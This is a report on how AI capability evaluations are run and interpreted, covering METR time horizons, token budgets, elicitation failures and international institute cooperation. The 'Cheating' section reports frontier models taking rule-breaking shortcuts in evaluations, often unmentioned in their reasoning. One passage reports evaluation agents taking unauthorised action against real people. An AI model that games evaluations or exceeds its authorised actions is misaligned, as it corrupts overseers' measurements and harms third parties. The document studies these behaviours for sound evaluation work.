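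The constant rate therefore seems a good model of repetitive work in which mistakes are permanent, but a poor model of tasks that depend on a single insight. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same formula to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, but notes that many depend on finding one correct simplification. An agent may finish quickly if it finds the simplification, but otherwise may fail however carefully it works. Human time would then depend mostly on how long people take to find the simplification, and much less on the number of steps.

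### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, so progress from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these gains are equal, using METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for AI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. The step from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

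This also conflicts with a constant failure rate per minute. At that rate, an agent that completes 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of 30-minute tasks, which are 15 times as long. If the two lengths are about equally difficult for AI, its success rate should be nearly the same on both.

The researchers compared four ways of predicting success from human time. The first was METR's own formula, with a separate slope for each AI model. The second gave all the AI models the same slope, which predicted better than METR's formula on 11 of 12 measures and served as the baseline. The other two were new:

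- Model 1 keeps the shared slope but replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that can never go down. The data determine where the curve is steep and where it is flat.
- Model 2 uses item response theory to give each task its own difficulty, scattered around the same kind of curve. It also allows for similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs of the same task.

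The allowance for repeated runs matters because runs agree more often than the baseline predicts. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI model on one task would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Model 2 therefore gives less weight to long series of runs.

To check the predictions, the researchers split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and tested it on the fifth. Keeping each family in one group prevents a model from doing well just because it was fitted to nearly identical tasks. They used four scoring rules, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, and both new models beat the baseline on all 12 combinations.

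The improvement came mainly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of their estimated horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The correction therefore changes estimates of past AI progress more than estimates of what current agents can do. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

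Nguyen and Fithian propose two charts for checking whether human time is a useful scale. The first plots each task's estimated difficulty against its human time. If the fitted curve is flat but the points are widely scattered, human time is a poor predictor of which tasks an agent can do, and a longer horizon means little. The second shows each AI model's predicted success rate at fixed task lengths, such as 4 minutes, 15 minutes and an hour, with the models in order of release. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes run close together, so a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of every length.

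METR's chart may still be a good record of progress in ability. After rescaling, Model 2's estimates of ability matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Model 2's own estimates of the horizons did. If the chart does track ability, its main problem is the axis label, because the distances between AI models show gains in ability but don't always correspond to lengths of human work.

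The charts show only whether time predicts difficulty, and whether it does so equally well at all lengths. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks resemble real work and that the human times are accurate. It is also unclear whether the flat stretch is a feature of software work in general or of the tasks METR chose. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be other flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than those in the suite, and that a straight-line fit would not reveal them.

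### Too few long tasks

The suite has always had the fewest tasks at the lengths that matter most for the newest models. During 2025, the leading models had horizons of between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that only 14 tasks were in that range. When METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of those 31.

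By the following month, METR (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes and 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour. The 82 short tasks, more than a third of the suite, therefore added almost nothing to the estimate.

Once an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond them, and the evaluator has to extrapolate. Suppose an agent completes 80% of eight-hour tasks and there is nothing longer to test it on. With a β of 0.6, its 50% horizon is about 40 hours, but with a β of 0.4 it is about 88 hours. The evaluator has to estimate β largely from shorter tasks, where a few broken tasks or unlucky runs can change the estimate.

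The effect is visible in METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, which is about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) warns against taking the number literally, even though Cotra works at METR. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR (2026) reports in a research note that correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The November update addresses the shortage of long tasks, but METR also wrote in the update's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

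### Doubling times

A doubling time is more robust than the horizons it is calculated from. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis, allowing for error in the human times in several ways. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. In every variation, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

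An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the human times would be too short for long tasks relative to short ones, and horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

The choice of tasks and starting date also affects the trend. METR's first study estimated that horizons doubled every seven months for models from 2019 onwards, which is about threefold growth per year. With the larger suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months for models released since 2023, or about sevenfold growth per year. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for the November update, or about tenfold growth per year.

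In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would take the leading 50% horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster than the trend, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. The working week that METR reported in November is close to the 40-hour mark.

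The UK AI Security Institute estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, and in February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year. Its suite has even fewer long tasks than METR's did, with only six that take a person eight hours or more. The newest models solve nearly all of them, which shows that their horizons are long but gives the institute little basis for estimating how long. Each additional task solved raises the success rate on long tasks by 17 percentage points, and if a model solves all six, the results don't show at what task length it would start to fail.

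## How compute budgets and test conditions change the estimate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) bases its doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks on tests that stopped every run at 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that results under this cap understate what the best models can do, but keeps the cap so that it can compare models over time. Because every success rate depends on choices like this one, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) attributes the rate it measures to a whole configuration (the model, tasks, environment, scaffold, rules and budget), not to the model alone.

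### Success at every budget

Suppose an agent has finished a task in 10% of runs by the time it has used 1 million tokens, in 30% by 10 million, and in 45% by 50 million. Each figure is a correct success rate for its budget, and a test with a token cap measures only one of them. If the success rate is still rising at the cap, the measured rate is a lower bound on what the agent could achieve with more tokens.

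McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report a study of these curves in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, and AISI summarises it in *More compute, more capability*. The researchers ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks, and added earlier results from two of AISI's cyber tests. Agents could submit as many answers as they liked, and when the text grew long, the software replaced older messages with a summary. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the top of other evaluators' typical range to the study's cap.

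| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

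AISI's summary also reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible because many evaluators already allow most of those 10 million tokens. An evaluator who stops at 7 million, for example, misses very little of the gain.

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a medical answer offers little to check.

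The curves somewhat overstate performance because a run counts as successful from its first correct submission, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one. In half of the runs, the agent also got feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack worked, but much less realistic for a question nobody has answered yet.

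### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator can spend 8 million tokens on one long run or on eight short ones. If every million tokens gives the agent an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, either way.

How a token budget is divided into runs matters when an agent has to build on earlier work. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance per million tokens of finding a workable approach, and then needs the rest of that million and two million more to carry it out. Runs of 1 million tokens will always fail, however many there are, so their results can't show how often longer runs would succeed. With a budget of 8 million tokens, two runs of 4 million have a 34% chance of at least one success, because each must find the approach within its first 2 million. One run of 8 million has a 47% chance.

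Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, used separate measurements of these two stages to predict the results of long runs. They gave four models 57 olympiad problems and measured how often each model produced a valid proof within 200,000 tokens. They then gave the models a sketch of a solution, at most 25 words long, and measured how often they could complete the proof as the budget grew. Dividing the first success rate by the second, both at 200,000 tokens, gives an estimate of the chance of finding a strategy in that time. If α is this chance and ε(j) is the chance of completing a proof within j blocks of 200,000 tokens, counting the block in which the model finds the strategy, the predicted success rate after K blocks is:

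s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)^(k−1) ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K

Each term covers the case where the model finds the strategy in block k and has the remaining blocks to use it.

GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs from a sketch within the first block, so a long run should do about as well as several short ones. The simple formula, which treats each block as a fresh chance, predicted its long runs with a typical error of 2.4 solved runs out of 171. Claude Opus 4.8 often needed longer to complete a proof, and for it the error was 7.2 with the simple formula and 2.9 with the two-stage formula. The two-stage formula did slightly worse than the simple one for GPT-5.5, so the extra measurement helps only when completing the work takes time.

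McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that used the whole cap with ten runs that each used a tenth of it, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench (where success meant reaching a set score), but by only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. A plateau within single runs therefore doesn't rule out gains from fresh starts. Splitting generally helped newer models less, and three of them did worse with it on FrontierMath, although that test had only 12 tasks. The gains are useful only to somebody who can recognise which run succeeded.

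### Why a cap removes the longest tasks first

AISI compared the human time for 289 software and cyber tasks with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each one. The token count rose as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long required about five to ten times as many tokens. The true exponent may be higher, because the comparison leaves out tasks that no agent solved within its budget.

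A fixed token cap therefore allows a full attempt at short tasks but cuts off many long ones. For example, no model finished The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of expert work. If every task needed tokens at that rate, an agent capped at 2.5 million could not finish any task that takes an expert longer than an hour and 40 minutes, however capable the agent was.

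At the current frontier, AISI estimates that the 80% horizon for cyber tasks is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also looks faster with the larger budget, where the trend in horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would double them every 2.9 months.

Neither horizon is precise. When AISI described the suite in May, its longest task took 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. The 2-hour horizon at 2.5 million tokens is hard to reconcile with Claude Mythos Preview's results, because the model had completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt within that budget. Some long tasks evidently need far fewer tokens than would be expected from the trend.

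A token budget 20 times larger lengthened the horizon about sevenfold. If tokens alone determined which tasks an agent could finish, the fitted exponents imply that the horizon should have lengthened at least twentyfold, so the budget was probably not the only limit.

### Caps on subtasks

When an evaluator multiplies subtask success rates, a token cap on each subtask test can make the product too low or too high. Suppose each of four booking stages takes an agent 1 million tokens half the time and 4 million the other half, and the agent always succeeds if it has enough tokens. A full run with 10 million tokens has enough for two slow stages but not three, so it finishes 11 times in 16, or about 69% of the time.

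If an evaluator divides the 10-million-token budget equally among the four stages, each stage test stops at 2.5 million tokens. The agent then passes each stage half the time, and multiplying the four pass rates gives an estimate of 6%. This method ignores the tokens that a fast stage leaves for a slow one. If each test instead gets the full 10 million tokens, the agent passes every stage and the estimate is 100%, but the agent has been allowed to use the same budget four times.

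A better method is to give each stage a generous cap and record how many tokens each successful test uses. The evaluator can then repeatedly draw one recorded amount at random for each stage, add the four amounts, and count how often the total fits within 10 million. In the example, this gives the correct 69%. The method assumes that whether one stage is slow doesn't depend on whether the others are. If a confusing website slows all four stages in half of the runs, those runs need 16 million tokens and the true rate is 50%. Evaluators can avoid this problem by carrying each run's unused budget over to the next stage, as Højmark and colleagues did with messages.

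### What a success costs

A low success rate means little unless you know how much each attempt costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. If an agent succeeds in 1% of runs and each run costs $1, a success costs $100 on average.

In one of Irregular's tests, a model exploited a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. In another, it broke into further machines on a network in about 4.2% of runs, but each run cost about $40, so each success cost $965. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved when the attacker can retry freely. It acknowledges that the argument is weaker if a failed attempt alerts the defender.

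Irregular also treats zero successes as a sign of a likely limit on capability, but the strength of that evidence depends heavily on how much the evaluator spent. After 100 failures at $1 each, the true success rate could still be near 3%, which would put the average cost of a success at about $34. Irregular recommends reporting the amount spent on unsolved tasks, since a failure after spending $10,000 is much stronger evidence of a limit than a failure after spending $2.

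The token budget per run also affects the cost per success. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that on hard challenges this cost first fell as the budget grew, because more runs succeeded, and then rose, because the extra tokens went to runs that failed anyway. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used its whole budget, the short runs would need 40 million tokens per success and the long ones 167 million. But repeating short runs doesn't help if the agent can't finish the task in a short run. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

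Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure can matter more than budget or price. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 10% of the time, at $1 per stage attempt. A complete success costs about $11,000 on average if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but $40 if it keeps each stage it has passed.

### Comparing agents by what they spend

In July 2026, METR compared methods for summarizing a curve of score against spending as a single number, but did not recommend one for general use. The table lists the main methods.

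| Metric | What it reports | Where it runs into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | The score for a set budget | The score is still rising at that budget |
| Score at the plateau | The score once more spending hardly helps | The curve never levels off |
| Cost at fixed score | The spending needed to reach a set score | The agent never reaches it |
| Time horizon | Human time for tasks the agent completes half the time | Pass-or-fail results discard partial improvements |
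| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent matches or beats people | The agent is better at every budget |
| Cost relative to people | Human cost divided by agent cost for the same score | The ratio may change with the score |

METR also warns that a curve taken from one long run can differ from a curve built from separate runs with different budgets. An agent told it has a day may plan differently from one told it has a week.

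The expenditure horizon suits problems where agents improve quickly at first and then stall, while people keep improving. METR (2026) tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Answers from two regular contributors implied that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours, which METR valued at about $2,500. In six agent runs, most of the money went on experiments, and the estimated horizons were between zero and $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of about 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

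### Failures that say little about ability

A larger token budget won't help a model if the scaffold cuts off its instructions. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents it as a way to avoid underestimating models. Early guidelines from METR divide failures into three kinds. Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on any task, such as a crashed environment, a wrong token limit or a refusal. Real failures, such as faulty technical reasoning, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, as when an agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

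METR advises evaluators to correct for spurious failures even during the final test, by repairing the fault and rerunning, by continuing from the point of failure, or by counting the run as a success. The last option is risky for long tasks, because a run that gets past one fault may still fail later. Real failures that remain in the final test should count as failures. METR based its categories of real and spurious failures on experience and had not tested them experimentally.

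A more elaborate scaffold doesn't necessarily improve a model's performance. METR (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did not have longer time horizons with their developers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, than with METR's default scaffolds.

Evaluators find many of these faults by reading transcripts, the full records of what an agent wrote and did. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting 71 cyber tasks. The researchers read a sample of failed runs, measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, then searched some of them for particular phrases and had a language model label the messages. About 30% of one model's runs formed an unusual cluster, each roughly 800 messages long. Nearly all of the model's messages in these runs were refusals, so its success rate showed little about what it could do on those tasks. Three other models often stopped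 using their tools partway through and asked the user for help or declared the task impossible.

A refusal rate of 30% would lower the estimate far more in a milestone test. If an agent refuses 30% of the tests at each of four stages, the product of the stage success rates falls to 24% of what it would be without refusals.

In their review, the researchers accepted the language model's labels without checking them, and they couldn't tell which faults a different prompt or scaffold would have fixed.

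### Cheating

Cheating can inflate scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI found attempts in all its cyber capability evaluations and by every model it checked, although nobody had prompted the models to cheat. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more.

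These are rates of attempts, and an attempt raises a score only if it works and the evaluator misses it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published results. It measured the rates by having a language model read whole transcripts, and it treats the rates as minimums because that model may miss cases. Asking the tested models about their cheating was unreliable, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. The cheating often didn't appear in their written reasoning either.

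The way cheating is scored can greatly change an estimate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

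None of these ways of scoring a run in which the model cheated shows how it would have done without cheating. Counting the run as a failure can make the estimate too low, because the model might have succeeded legitimately. Excluding the run can make the estimate too high if models cheat more on tasks they find hard. Repairing the task and running it again would be more informative, but it takes more work and the model may find another shortcut.

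Evaluators who grade milestones need to check for cheating at each one. If an agent honestly passes each of four stages 10% of the time, and passes another 10% of the time through undetected cheating, multiplying the stage pass rates gives an estimate for the whole task that is 16 times too high.

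## How institutes develop and share evaluation methods

Test conditions affect success rates so much that two competent evaluators can test the same model on the same tasks and get different results. Government institutes have run joint tests since 2024, partly to measure these differences. A rough division of work has emerged. The UK's AISI builds much of the shared software, NIST in the US writes guidance, and an international network of institutes compares results and agrees on common practice. University researchers supply many of the tasks, and AI companies decide who can test their unreleased models.

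### A team that checks the institute's own claims

In its research agenda of May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says its Science of Evaluations team aims to be "an independent voice" on measurements by AISI and other organisations. The team stress-tests the claims, experiments and analysis that AISI relies on when it judges models. Because the team is part of AISI, its checks can't replace an outsider's. AISI also criticises the field for having little agreement on methods or terms, immature tools and careless data analysis. Apollo Research had made similar criticisms a year earlier.

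The team also builds statistical tools for other evaluators. One of its aims in 2025 was a package for measuring uncertainty when data are scarce. AISI's software for hierarchical models serves this purpose. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, a newer tool called optstop continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

Evaluators can sometimes estimate success on a multi-stage task more precisely by moving runs from easy stages to hard ones. For example, if an agent passes one stage 90% of the time and the next 10% of the time, the evaluator might have 200 runs to divide between them. With 100 runs per stage, the standard error of the estimated overall success rate, which is the product of the two stage rates, is about 30% of that rate. With 20 runs on the easy stage and 180 on the hard one, it is about 24%. But a stopping rule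 that depends on the results can bias the estimate. If an evaluator stops at the first success and reports one divided by the number of runs, the estimate will average 26% for an agent whose true success rate is 10%.

The team's most ambitious aim is to predict a new model's results before testing it, using the model's attributes and the results of earlier models. A good forecast would show which tasks are worth running. It would also help evaluators catch faults, because a score far from the forecast would give them a reason to read the transcripts.

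### The same test in three countries

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on the same public benchmarks. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

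| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

All three institutes had put eight worked examples in the GSM8K prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. They found the cause of the gap only by exchanging code and logs. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning.

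The margins in the table match one standard error for a test of GSM8K's size (1,319 questions). They allow for chance but not for mistakes in the software, and Singapore's correction was more than ten times as large as either margin. The same mistake at each of four stages would lower the product of their success rates from 86% to 65%.

The SQuAD gap arose because the US institute chose to ask for step-by-step reasoning and spent time improving its instructions, while the other two institutes used basic ones. None of the scores is wrong, but a reader who saw only one would not know that a different prompt could change it by nearly ten points. The institutes found it more informative to report the range of scores across prompts.

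### Inspect and common logs

AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, as open source in April 2024. An evaluation in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for the model or agent to follow, and a scorer. The software sends the requests, runs the tools and logs what happened. AISI has since added a collection of ready-made evaluations, secure environments for agents, and a tool for searching transcripts. Singapore has a similar framework called Moonshot, and the 2024 pilot used both.

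The network presented its next joint exercise in Paris in February 2025. For this exercise, the institutes agreed on prompts for the cybersecurity tests beforehand and used Inspect. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that this sped up the review and saved members time they might otherwise have spent reconciling their logs.

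Common logs are especially useful for pooling subtask results. Suppose one institute tests how well an agent finds flights and allows 100 messages per run, while another tests payment and allows 30. Multiplying their success rates would give an estimate for an agent that nobody has tested. If both logs record every message, a third evaluator can recalculate the search result with a limit of 30 by counting as successes only the runs that succeeded within 30 messages. This assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way if it had known about the tighter limit. Evaluators can also see from the logs whether the prompts differed, but they can't use the logs to correct for that difference.

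A drawback of sharing code is that any error in it affects every institute that uses it. The three institutes in the pilot noticed the GSM8K problem because their separate programs gave different results. If they had all used the same faulty program, their matching results would have looked like confirmation.

### Testing agents together

The third exercise, in July 2025, shows how several groups can develop and use the same method. It used a version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles created by academic researchers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, wrote that version and the agents. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results, partly with AISI's hierarchical software.

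*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two models, called E and F, on Cybench and on 79 easier tasks from another benchmark, InterCode. Each model had ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any setting did. For example, Model E solved about 68% of the InterCode tasks and 11% of the Cybench tasks, while changes to the prompt had no significant effect.

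Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off. This is what Milletarì and Kundu's formula predicts, since repeated runs don't reduce the variation between tasks. The intervals were still wide after ten attempts.

Faulty tasks were a larger problem. A keyword search found signs of test environment problems in 40% of Model F's failed InterCode attempts and 13% of Model E's. Both models failed all ten attempts at one task, apparently because the simulated computer couldn't reach a file that opened normally in a web browser. The instructions for another task misnamed a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. Those failures change the average over 79 tasks by only half a percentage point. But if that task were one stage in a chain, and the agent passed it in the other six attempts, the error would cut the estimate for the whole chain by 40%.

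The write-up also mistakenly swaps two models in its list of key findings. Readers can catch this because it includes the detailed results, which show that Model E did worse at higher temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is) and that Model F was largely unaffected.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each of the network's ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models too. Kenya progressed from checking answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks on fraud, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model. The documents don't show whether they chose these roles. An institute that has only written or graded tasks may not be able to replicate the test. In the 2025 exercise, automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili,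 and the institutes with speakers who could spot the errors had little control over the graders.

### Written guidance

In January 2026, CAISI published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments by the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary. Academic groups influence such documents partly through comments. For example, Princeton University researchers submitted their findings on agent reliability in a *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

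NIST's February 2026 paper on statistical models separates accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy on similar questions and addresses how to calculate the uncertainty of each. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. It gives a valid interval for accuracy on similar questions, but too wide an interval for accuracy on the fixed test. Mixed models, which are closely related to the hierarchical models AISI uses, can narrow the interval for similar questions but require more assumptions.

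These models can also show differences that are not visible in an average score. The language models that NIST tested scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions. A model tended to get the same table problem either always right or always wrong, while its answers to the same logic question varied more. A second attempt should therefore help more with the logic questions, if someone can recognise the right answer.

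NIST has made less progress on carrying uncertainty from parts to a whole. A pilot of its ARIA evaluation programme combined separate indicators in "measurement trees", which resemble capability graphs. NIST lists weighting the indicators and carrying their uncertainty through the tree as future work, so the score at the top does not yet have a margin of error calculated from the indicators.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was founded in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus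 on the science of measurement. Members agree that uncertainty estimates are critical, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what evaluators should disclose as an open question.

The network completed its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the US draft and is meant for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It advises them to measure a capability's components separately, or at least without confusing them with the main capability. It also advises them to keep full logs, including the model version, the provider, the exact code and all settings.

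NAAIMES recommends tuning prompts on 70–80% of the tasks and using the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. This prevents evaluators from choosing a prompt that happens to suit the test, but it makes the result less precise. Cybench has 40 tasks, so only 8 to 12 would be left for the final result, and the standard error could be around 16 percentage points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a different split would make sense for small sets of expensive agent tasks.

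The guidance does not cover agents or the interpretation of results, which are central to estimates from subtasks. For agents, it refers evaluators to the US draft, a protocol from METR and two academic papers. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will next give particular attention to agents.

### What each body reports

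The bodies use different headline estimates and different margins of error.

| Body | Headline estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, cyber ranges | Completed attacks, often out of ten runs, and average steps | The number of runs, from which a reader can calculate an interval |
| NIST, statistical models | Accuracy on a fixed test or on similar questions | 95% interval, wider for similar questions |
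| Network, 2024 pilot | Benchmark score | One standard error for the UK and US, none for Singapore |
| Network, 2025 cyber tests | Effect of each setting on success | 95% interval |
| METR | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities index | 90% interval relative to two reference models |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 milestone study | Success rate calculated from stages | Upper limit with 97.5% probability |

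A reader has to convert these margins to the same confidence level before comparing them. For example, the US margin of 0.5 points on GSM8K becomes about 1 point at 95% confidence. The margins also allow for different sources of uncertainty, as NIST's two intervals show. None would reliably cover a fault like the one in Singapore's first GSM8K result.

Only the DeepMind figure is a whole-task probability calculated from the task's stages. The others measure whole tasks, count steps, or summarise results over many tasks. Government institutes have done much to standardise how evaluators run tests and keep records, but they have not agreed on how to report estimates built from subtasks.

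### Access and secrecy

AI companies contribute evaluation methods, as DeepMind did with milestones. They also decide who can test a model before its release, for how long and with what tools. The UK and US institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. UK AISI describes its continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It has also signed agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

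Adan and colleagues point out that the contract terms are usually secret, so outsiders can't tell how much a company influenced a test. They cite a standard for independent evaluation that calls for open-ended use of the model, enough time and computing power, and freedom to choose methods and present results. They also warn that evaluators who depend on a company for access may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead the company to withdraw it.

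Short access limits what an evaluator can learn from a test. Suppose a company gives an evaluator one week with a model, each run takes 12 hours, and the evaluator can do ten at a time. That allows 140 runs. If all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.1% at 95% confidence. Testing the stages separately would help, but building the starting point for each stage takes time, so the evaluator would need to prepare them before the week begins.

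Repeating a published test is often harder still. The joint exercises mostly used models with downloadable weights, which any institute with enough computing power can run, but the 2025 exercise withheld the models' names, so an outsider can't repeat it exactly. Governments are often more interested in closed models, which an outsider can test only with the company's permission or through a public service that may run the model differently. NAAIMES warns that providers can offer the same model with different capabilities, for example because they have compressed it or reduced the amount of text it can handle.

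Evaluators also keep many tasks secret to avoid helping attackers and to keep the answers out of training data. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it cannot publish all of its methods. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold details such as cyber datasets and ways around a model's safeguards. Rerunning a test can also be dangerous. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

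A second institute could check secret results by running the same tasks in confidence, although the public would still have to trust both institutes. NIST has also started a programme called AITE, which tests models on data that their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will begin with models that process both images and text. Hidden data would protect a test from memorised answers, but outsiders could not check the questions for the kind of error that the institutes found in InterCode.

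## Testing whether an estimate is valid and predicts new results

Institutes that agree on software, prompts and logs can reproduce one another's results exactly and still measure the wrong thing. Evaluators also need to check whether their tests measure the ability they care about, and whether the results predict what an agent will do on other tasks.

### Content, construct and predictive validity

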